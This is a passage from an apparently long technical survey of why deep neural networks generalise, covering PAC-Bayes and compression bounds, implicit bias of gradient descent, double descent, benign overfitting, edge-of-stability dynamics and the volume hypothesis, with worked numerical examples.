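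These examples do not contradict the theorem about finite VC dimension. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning in general and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular data source.

The network's error on the reversed data set is higher than its true error, which is the opposite of overfitting. The argument might therefore not apply to a bound that limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error, though Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no technique that gives purely one-sided bounds. They also did not rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation.

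### Bounds based on description length

A different kind of bound leaves the set of functions as large as it is. In the proof for a finite set, every function receives an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares do not have to be equal. Choose a probability P(h) for every function h before seeing the data, and give h the share P(h)·δ. The same two steps then give

$$\text{error on new data} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

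One way to choose P is to fix a code for describing functions, much like a file format. If the code describes h in b bits, set P(h) = 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69b. (These probabilities add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another.)

A million 32-bit parameters take 32 million bits if the code simply lists them, and the limit is 15 again. But suppose the code can describe the trained network in 10,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, the limit becomes

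$$\sqrt{\frac{6931 + 3}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.26$$

The architecture can still represent every function it could before. The limit is lower because it now depends on the length of one description instead of the size of the whole set of functions.

Such a bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a code fixed in advance almost certainly can't use far fewer bits to describe a function that fits them. The bound for that function is therefore about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. With 50,000 examples, the bound is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

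*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea from a single function to a probability distribution Q over parameter settings. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P, the distribution chosen in advance. A weight that works equally well anywhere between 0.5 and 1 takes less information to specify than one that has to be 0.7312. A trained network surrounded by many others that work equally well can therefore have a small KL term even if it has millions of parameters.

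### How close the bounds come

Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. Their networks had 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, they placed a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters and adjusted its centre and spread to minimise the bound.

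The PAC-Bayes bounds guaranteed an error of at most 16% to 22%, depending on the network, while the measured test error was about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was 135%, which guarantees nothing. The best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks ran from 26 million to 187 million, too large to give a useful bound. One weakness is that the PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomised network, which draws new parameters from a distribution for every prediction, not to the original trained network.

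Later bounds are tighter. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of parameters. With at least 95% probability, the network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

A bound on a language model's loss can be non-vacuous but still far from useful. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features in use instead of the number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, while guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary gives 15.62 bits. The guarantee is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 tokens, whereas the measured loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 165. With a sample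 of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 was vacuous. The bound for Google's larger Gemma-2B was further below the guessing baseline, at 13.60 bits against 17.97.

The tightest recent bounds cover only the last stage of training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with rewards for answers that a program could check. To shorten the description of the changes made by fine-tuning, they first trained a "teacher" model in a standard way, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting a small set of numbers, which they rounded to five possible values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its description was on average almost 15,000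 times shorter.

The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but above the original model's accuracy in all four domains. In the three domains with roughly 450,000 training problems each, the penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points. By the formula above, a penalty of that size corresponds to a description of about a kilobyte.

The description can be this short because it covers only the changes made by fine-tuning. The original model counts as fixed in advance, so its four billion parameters add nothing to the penalty. The bound is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning did not overfit, but it does not explain why the original model generalises. It also does not apply if new problems come from a different source.

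### Is deep learning mysterious?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. The puzzling results, including *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, also occur in much simpler models. Wilson thinks PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds, whose main ideas are decades old, explain them all.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty on its coefficients that is larger for higher powers of x. Suppose the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x and the cubic y = x³ − 3x² + 3x both fit them exactly, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 9. If the penalty is the sum of 2ʲ times the square of the coefficient of xʲ, it is 2 for the line and 62 for the cubic, so a method that minimises the penalty selects the line over the cubic. The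 same method can still fit pure noise by using the higher powers. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, a preference among functions that excludes none of them. He also describes an earlier experiment in which a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fitted CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalised reasonably well.

This is a good answer to the claim that theory has no measure by which large trained networks are simple, but a less complete answer to Nagarajan and Kolter. Setting the noise weights of their linear classifier to zero would give it a short description and a good bound, but they proved that no uniform bound can extend this guarantee to the original classifier. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples. Many of the non-vacuous bounds apply to compressed or randomised networks, and compression or randomisation may remove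 the same kind of irregularity. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform almost as well as the originals, and that some newer bounds for language models do not rely on this kind of compression.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a further objection about what the bounds explain. A compression bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it depends on the data. The theorem also does not favour functions that people would consider simple. A code could give short descriptions to a few very complicated functions, and if one of them fit the data, its bound would be just as tight.

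Wilson answers part of this with the classical result that translating a description from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed length, typically a few kilobytes. That is negligible for a model trained on terabytes of text, but it matters for one trained on 50,000 images, where the whole description has to fit into 18 kilobytes for the bound to mean anything. Five extra kilobytes can raise the bound from 0.26 to about 0.6.

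Both sides accept the theorem and largely agree that it doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a function with a short description, when the same architecture can also represent functions that fit every training image and fail on the test images. A bound of this kind can be computed only after training has produced a network. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and calls the reason an open question.

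## Which of the many fitting functions does gradient descent choose?

Suppose a model has two weights and fits its only training example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Every point on this line is a solution, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). With the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the derivative with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at zero, they stay equal and end at (1, 1).

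Of all the solutions, (1, 1) has the smallest *norm*, which is the length of the weight vector. Its norm is √2, compared with 2 for (2, 0). The loss has no term that favours a small norm. The result depends on the starting point, since gradient descent from (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). It also depends on the algorithm, since a method that adjusts one weight at a time can go from (0, 0) to (2, 0). A preference that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss is called an *implicit bias*.

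The same thing happens in any linear model with squared loss and more weights than examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. Any other solution differs from the one gradient descent reaches by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, and by Pythagoras's theorem, adding that vector makes the weights longer. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, give the formula for this minimum-norm solution:

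$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

Each row of X is a training input, and y lists the targets. "Linear" here means linear in the weights. The inputs can be powers of a number or the outputs of a fixed hidden layer, so the function can be curved.

### Why test error can peak and then fall

The minimum-norm solution explains double descent in linear models. Suppose that the correct output always equals the first of three features. One training example has features (1, 0, 1) and the correct label, 1. The other has features (1, 0.1, −1) and the label 1.2, which includes an error of 0.2. Gradient descent from zero then gives these results:

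| Features in the model | Weights | Prediction for (1, 1, 0), where 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| First two | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| All three | 1.10, 0.06 and −0.10 | 1.16 |

With one weight, the model cannot fit both labels and averages out the error. With two, exactly one solution fits both. The examples differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so that feature needs a weight of 2 to produce the extra 0.2. With three weights, many solutions fit. The one with the smallest norm relies mostly on the third feature, where the examples differ by 2, so a small weight is enough.

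Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). They passed 10,000 MNIST digits through a hidden layer of fixed random waves and fitted only the output weights, choosing the solution with the smallest norm when there were several. As they added waves, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 waves, where the classifier was useless. With still more waves, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum.

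When the numbers of weights and examples are equal, some combination of features usually varies very little across the training set, and fitting noise along that combination requires very large weights. Adding features makes it possible to fit the same labels with smaller weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with ten data points that had a single input variable. After adjusting for the number of units, the norm of the weights was about 695 with 40 random ReLU units and 159 with 4,000, and the curve from the larger model was visibly smoother. A smaller norm helps only if the true function is smooth in the same sense, which Belkin and colleagues think is common in real data.

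For a classifier with several outputs, the peak comes when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples times the number of classes. Belkin and colleagues found the peak at this point for a network with one hidden layer. By this count, the threshold is 500,000 parameters for CIFAR-10 and about a billion for ImageNet, where many networks at the time had fewer.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same peak in larger networks. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained the image classifier ResNet18 at many widths. Test error peaked at the width where the network could only just fit the training set. Without wrong labels, the peak flattened into a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

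Nakkiran and colleagues argued that parameter count only partly explains test error. They defined a training procedure's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so the test error of one large network can fall, rise and fall again as training continues. Adding data moves the peak in test error towards larger networks, and some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. They conjectured that making a network more complex can increase test error only when its effective complexity is close to the number of examples, but they could not say how close.

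Double descent attracted attention because it seemed to contradict textbook statistics. Wilson traces it to work by Opper about three decades earlier. It matters less in practice, because stopping training early or adding regularisation can remove the peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The conflict with the textbooks also depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses on unseen inputs and found that this number can fall as the network grows.

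### When is it harmless to fit noise?

A function that fits wrong labels exactly must be wrong at those training points, but its predictions elsewhere may be little affected. *Benign overfitting* means fitting noisy data perfectly while still predicting new data almost as well as possible. Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens in minimum-norm linear regression.

Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. The first k directions are the important ones, and the rest are weak. Apart from constant factors, noise of variance σ² in the labels adds this much to the squared error on new data:

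$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Here n is the number of examples, and k is the smallest number for which the variances left after removing the k largest add up to at least a certain multiple of n times the largest one left. R is roughly the number of weak directions, and exactly that number if they all have the same variance.

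Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001. Then the noise adds about 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02 times its own variance to the prediction error. With only 2,000 weak directions, it adds about half its variance. The total variance across directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, as it is in the first case, where it is 20, or the fit distorts the true signal.

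Each training example has an almost unique pattern of values along the weak directions, and the minimum-norm solution uses that pattern to store the example's noise in the weights. A new example's pattern is nearly perpendicular to the stored ones, so the noise has little effect on its prediction. The noise coordinates in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier behaved in the same way. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) conjectured in *Deep learning* that trained networks are also the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise.

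These conditions are strict if the number of directions is infinite and their variances stay fixed as data accumulates. The variances must then fall almost exactly like 1/k, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more patterns of variance meet the conditions if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that benign overfitting can also occur for solutions that minimise other norms, which matters because other algorithms may minimise other norms.

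In practice, fitting noise in the training data usually raises the error on new data. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) distinguished three outcomes as the number of examples grows while the kind of data stays the same. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the best possible value. In tempered overfitting, it settles somewhat above that value. In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit or, for a classifier, approaches the error of random guessing.

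A method that copies the label of the most similar training example is tempered. If 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, it will copy a wrong label about 20% of the time, however much data it has. Taking a majority vote among the most similar examples, and slowly increasing their number as the dataset grows, makes the extra error from wrong labels shrink towards zero, but the method then no longer fits every training label.

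Neural networks that fit every label are also tempered, according to the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues. They trained a large image classifier to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some of the training labels flipped. Flipping more labels led to more errors on the test images, and this effect did not disappear as the training set grew. When they trained a smaller network on handwritten digits and stopped after a single pass through the data, its overfitting was benign.

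They also proved a result for kernel regression, which chooses the fitting function with the smallest norm in a space of functions. If the kernel's eigenvalues, which correspond to the variances above, fall like k to the power −α, with α above 1, the error from fitting noise settles at α − 1 times the noise variance. This error approaches zero only as α approaches 1, which agrees with the narrow condition of Bartlett and colleagues.

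### Wide margins

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, making all its weights larger always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and there is no smallest-norm solution to reach. But the direction of the weights, which alone determines the classifier's answers, converges.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the *maximum margin*, which places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example. Their theorem covers any data that a flat boundary through the origin can separate.

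Each example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, which measures how firmly the example is on the correct side of the boundary. An example with a score of 1 contributes about 2.7 times as much as one with a score of 2. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary matter, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

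Gradient descent approaches this direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically proportional to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore divides the loss by a thousand but the error in the direction by only two. As a result, a classifier's accuracy on held-out data can keep improving long after it fits every training label. The loss on held-out data can rise at the same time, because larger weights make the classifier's remaining mistakes more confident.

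The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this theorem to generalisation. Classical bounds guarantee a low error for a linear classifier with a large margin, however many weights it has, and gradient descent finds the largest margin available. It is less clear how far the argument extends to neural networks, though Simon and colleagues cite later proofs for some nonlinear networks. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, has a different bias.

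### Strong patterns and slow waves first

Depth introduces a bias of its own, even without ReLUs. A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. It can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. Take the simplest case, in which the network has to learn a number S as the product of two weights a and b. If the weights start equal and gradient descent takes very small steps, their product s = ab changes at the rate

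$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(S - s)$$

The product s grows slowly while it is close to zero, then quickly, and levels off at its target, S. Suppose a network has to learn two targets, 3 and 1, and both products start at 0.001. At time 2, the first product has reached 98% of its target and the second only 5%. A model with a single weight for each target would have reached 86% of each by then.

A matrix that turns inputs into outputs breaks down into separate patterns, each with a strength called its *singular value*. The number of patterns is the matrix's *rank*. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, 2013) solved the equations for deep linear networks and found long plateaus followed by sudden improvements. The network learns its patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest, so partway through training it computes a matrix of low rank. The exact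 solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and carefully aligned starting weights. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights, greater depth and noisier batches all strengthen the effect.

Learning strong patterns first could help a network generalise if the strong patterns are real and the weak ones are noise. But the order of learning doesn't by itself determine the final function. If the data determine the whole matrix and training continues long enough, the network learns the weak patterns too, so the benefit depends on stopping training before it does.

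Gradient descent also tends to learn smooth functions before wiggly ones, which is called *spectral bias*. In an experiment in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), ReLU networks trained on a sum of waves learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as large. Small random changes to the parameters also destroyed the fast waves more easily. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that the time to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so a wave that is ten times as fast takes a hundred times as long. (The calculation treats training as almost linear, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel.) So if slow waves are enough to fit the examples, the network fits the examples before it has learned much of any fast waves.

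Spectral bias also occurs in image classifiers, but lower frequency does not always mean higher accuracy. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured how quickly these networks' outputs change as the image changes. Modifications that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to make the function vary faster overall, but more slowly near the examples of each class. A theory that predicts only "smooth functions" does not describe this pattern, which makes sense for a classifier because its answer should stay the same within a class and change abruptly between classes.

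### The edge of stability

The results so far mostly assume that gradient descent takes small steps. With larger steps, the learning rate limits where training can settle. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 15, this factor is −0.5, so w jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps w is 58 times as large. In general, w moves away from the minimum when the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

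A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature is called its *sharpness*. In a quadratic approximation of the loss, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that when gradient descent uses the full training set, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers just above it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling in the long run.

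The two-parameter loss ½vw², where v is the curvature in the direction of w, shows why training does not blow up. If training starts at v = 21 and w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature is above 20, so w swings back and forth with growing size. But each step also lowers v by 0.05w², so larger swings reduce the curvature faster. After ten steps, w has grown to 1.82 and v has fallen to 19.92, which is below 20, so the swings start to shrink.

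Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this argument that uses the third derivatives of the loss, and report that it closely predicts the path of the parameters. They see it as a reason to treat the learning rate as a form of regularisation, since a higher rate forces training into flatter regions. Researchers know why the sharpness rises in the first place for deep linear networks, but not for realistic ones.

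According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), training on small batches usually keeps the sharpness below 2/η. The noise from the batches tends to be strongest in the sharpest directions, so it pushes the parameters out of narrow valleys more easily than out of wide ones.

### Do flat solutions generalise better?

Many researchers have suggested that trained networks do well on new data because gradient descent tends to find flat minima. At a flat minimum, the parameters can change somewhat without affecting the loss, which makes PAC-Bayes bounds tighter.

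Laurent Dinh and co-authors objected in 2017 that multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number, and dividing the weights out of it by the same number, can change the sharpness without changing the function. Suppose the network a·ReLU(wx) has a single training example, where both the input and the target are 1. With the loss ½(aw − 1)², every pair of positive weights with aw = 1 fits perfectly, and the sharpness is a² + w². For a = 1 and w = 1 it is 2, and for a = 10 and w = 0.1 it is 100.01. Both settings compute the same function and so generalise equally well, which means that sharpness alone cannot explain how well a function generalises.

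Huang and Deng favour *local entropy* over curvature at a single point. Local entropy measures how many low-loss parameter settings lie near a solution. They think this resolves the ambiguity and explains why noisy training drifts towards broad regions. But if "near" means within a fixed distance, local entropy also changes when the weights are rescaled. In the example, changing w by 0.1 alters the output by 10% at the first setting and by 100% at the second. A PAC-Bayes bound has the same weakness if its starting distribution has a fixed width. The bound is still valid, but it can be loose for one setting and tight for another that computes the same function.

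Another reply is that gradient descent is not equally likely to reach all the rescaled versions. With a learning rate of 0.1, it can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is far above the limit of 20. Some functions are also sharp at every rescaling. If the target were 30 instead of 1, a² + w² would be at least 60 at every solution, and gradient descent could not settle on any of them at this learning rate. A limit on sharpness can therefore restrict which functions training finds, even though the sharpness of one parameter setting is a poor guide to its function.

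That saves part of the claim but does not establish that the excluded functions are the ones that generalise badly. The steep function in the example would be the right one if the target were 30. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at slightly altered parameters as well as at the current ones, provides practical support. However, Huang and Deng note that some kinds of label noise can reverse the drift of stochastic gradient descent towards flatness.

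### Memorised facts that form a map

The biases described so far all favour solutions that are in some way simpler or quicker to find. A recent result on memorisation is harder to explain that way. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to memorise the links in a network of points. The network consisted of many separate paths of equal length leading out from a central point. In each training example, the model was given one point and had to name a point linked to it. No link could be deduced from the others, so the model had to memorise them all.

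There are two ways to do this. In a lookup table, each point has an arbitrary vector, and a weight matrix W records which pairs are linked. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the information, because linked points have similar vectors. With Φ(u) for the vector of point u, the simplest formulas for the score of a link between u and v are

$$\text{lookup: } \ \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometry: } \ \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

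The difference matters for questions that the individual links do not answer directly, such as which neighbour of the centre a path starts from, given the path's last point. With a lookup table, a model has to trace the path back one link at a time, for up to ten links. Learning to do that from the final answer alone should be extremely hard, for much the same reason that parity is hard to learn. In the right geometry, all the points on a path have similar vectors, so the answer is the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches that of the last point.

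Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on all the links, in both directions, and on the answers for 75% of the paths. The models answered the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, in networks of up to 50,000 points. The models' vectors had formed a map, with the two ends of each path close together. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, did the same.

Several explanations seem natural, and the experiments count against each of them:

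| Possible reason for the geometry | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The questions about paths require it. | It also forms when the model trains only on single links. |
| The model has no room for a lookup table. | With the vectors frozen, the same small models fit the links with a lookup table. |
| Weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units) favours it. | It also forms in wide models without either of them. |
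| Gradient descent finds it sooner. | On a small example, the lookup table formed in 2 steps and the geometry in about 100. |
| It is simpler. | For these paths, the lookup table needs at most twice as many bits and has at most twice the norm. |

The last point is not quite conclusive, since a factor of two could still favour the geometry. But the difference disappears if the model uses separate vectors for inputs and outputs, and a geometry still forms. It is less tidy, and neighbouring points can end up far apart. In ordinary learning problems, by contrast, the advantage of a simple rule over a lookup table grows with the number of examples.

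Spectral bias explains part of the result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also studied a model with only two layers, which turns each point into a vector and compares the vectors directly. The vectors came to depend on only the few patterns that vary most slowly from point to point along the links. These patterns reflect the overall layout of the network of links, because they dominate when one counts routes of many steps instead of single links. Earlier theories predicted such a bias only if the vectors were short, training stopped early or some other constraint kept the model simple. Here it appeared without any of these conditions, even when each vector had 100 numbers, more than there were points. The cross-entropy loss seems to cause the bias, but this has been only partly proved.

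This two-layer model cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so it cannot explain why the geometry predominates in a transformer, which can store both. The maps in the transformers were also less orderly than those in the two-layer model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers learn a mixture of the two kinds of memory, but do not say what determines the proportions.

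## Are simple functions more common among the networks that fit the data?

Gradient descent may find simple functions even if it isn't biased towards them. If most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any method that finds a fit will find a simple one. Researchers call this explanation the *volume hypothesis*, because a function's volume in parameter space is the share of all parameter settings that compute it.

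The effect appears even in a network with two hidden units, a₁ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ReLU(w₂x), whose four weights can each be −1, 0 or 1. There are 81 settings. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1. Fourteen settings fit it: ten compute ReLU(x), two compute |x| and two compute x. For ReLU(x), one unit does all the work and the other must contribute nothing, which can happen in five ways because either of its weights can be zero. The functions |x| and x need exact values for all four weights. A random choice among the fits therefore gives the one-unit function 71% of the time. ("Simple" here means needing few units. By other standards, x is the simplest of the three.)

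### What random networks compute before training

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias in networks with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs. Seven bits form 128 strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions, and the network can express almost all of them. When they drew random parameters up to ten billion times, some functions turned up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all the functions were equally common. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). If that pattern continues down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample covers only about ten.

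To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and estimated how far a compression method could shorten it. All the common functions had short descriptions. This agrees with a general bound from information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. A larger network that assigned labels to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern.

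To test whether this bias helps explain why trained networks succeed, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied its strength in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer networks with the activation function tanh, for which larger random weights weaken the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 strings and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

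Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a billion times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 30, so each of the simpler functions must be about a billion times as likely as each of the complex ones for the two groups to be equally common. The networks with smaller weights had a preference of about this strength.

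Changing the random weights also changes where gradient descent starts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of volume. Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence. They combined each function's probability among random networks with its error on the data, and this predicted quite accurately how complex the functions found by stochastic gradient descent would be. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, found that larger starting weights also reduced accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but noted that gradient descent could add useful biases of its own.

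### Why simplicity needs suitable data

A preference for simple functions cannot help with every target. Suppose a learner has seen 64 of the 128 strings. For any string it has not seen, half of the functions that fit its examples output 1 and the other half output 0. If each of these functions is equally likely to be the target, every prediction has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the learner prefers. This is a case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*: averaged over all possible targets, all learning methods do equally well on inputs outside the training set.

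A network biased towards simple functions therefore does better on simple targets and worse on others. It does well in practice only if practical tasks mostly have simple targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that they do because real data have a lot of structure, but that is a claim about the data rather than about networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) consider the bias more fundamental than the volume hypothesis, because the bias depends on the network and how its parameters are drawn, while whether most fits generalise also depends on the target.

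### Copies of a small network inside a large one

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the two-unit example. It analyses *guess and check*, a method that draws random parameters until they fit every training example. The proof assumes that each weight can take only a limited number of values, and that some small network, the *teacher*, gives the correct label for every input.

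Suppose the large network has 100 inputs, a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and no biases. The teacher has only five hidden units, and each weight can take 16 values, including zero. To copy the teacher, give five of the large network's units the teacher's weights and set the output weights of the other 995 units to zero. This fixes 500 input weights and all 1,000 output weights. The remaining 99,500 weights can have any values, because they no longer affect the output. A random draw therefore computes the teacher's function with probability at least

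$$16^{-1500} \approx e^{-4159}$$

That share is tiny, but with enough examples, the settings that fit the data and still compute a bad function take up even less of the parameter space. A function that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs gets n random examples right with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/10). So the settings that fit the data but compute such functions have a share below e^(−n/10), on average over training sets. The copies of the teacher fit every training set, so their share stays the same. With 42,000 examples, the bad fits have a share below e^(−4200), and the copies' share is more than e⁴¹ times as large. A bound that counts all 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million examples.

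Each extra hidden unit adds 101 weights, but only one of them needs a specific value for the network to copy the teacher. This is why a large network can generalise from far fewer examples than you would expect from its parameter count.

A function can be typical of the networks that fit the data even if gradient descent struggles to learn it. For example, a network with 15 hidden units can compute the parity of 15 bits out of 30. With 300 hidden units and whole-number weights from −16 to 15, the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues guarantees that guess and check has at least a 95% probability of learning this function to within 10% error from about 27,000 examples, though guess and check might need an astronomical number of guesses. Gradient descent did no better than chance on parities of about this size in a network of the same width.

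### Continuous weights and wrong labels

If weights can be any real numbers, the copies described above have zero volume, because each copied weight must have one exact value. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem by letting the copied weights vary slightly. It also gives the spare ReLUs strongly negative biases and small incoming weights from the copied units, so these ReLUs always output zero and their outgoing weights can have any values within the allowed range. The volume of these near-copies depends on how much the small network's weights can change without noticeably changing its output.

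Their main theorem concerns a random choice among all the parameter settings that match every training label to within a tolerance τ. It assumes that a small ReLU network matches the true function to within τ/2 on all possible inputs. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{share of new inputs with an error above } \tau \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}\right)$$

Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. Õ leaves out constants, logarithms and a dependence on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The bound holds for whichever suitable small network makes it lowest, even if nobody knows what that network is.

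The rate, wdWD, grows in proportion to W, while the number of parameters in a deep network grows like W²D. If the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and the small one has width 10 and depth 3, wdWD is 300,000, compared with at least nine million parameters. But the rate leaves out large factors, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of examples needed grows than for calculating that number. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the full formula requires more than eight million examples, multiplied by a further constant, before the theorem guarantees anything.

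Madhow and Wang also allowed an adversary to change m of the labels by a limited amount. The random network must fit the wrong labels too, but the bound on its error relative to the true function is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{W(wD+m)\,d}{n}\right)$$

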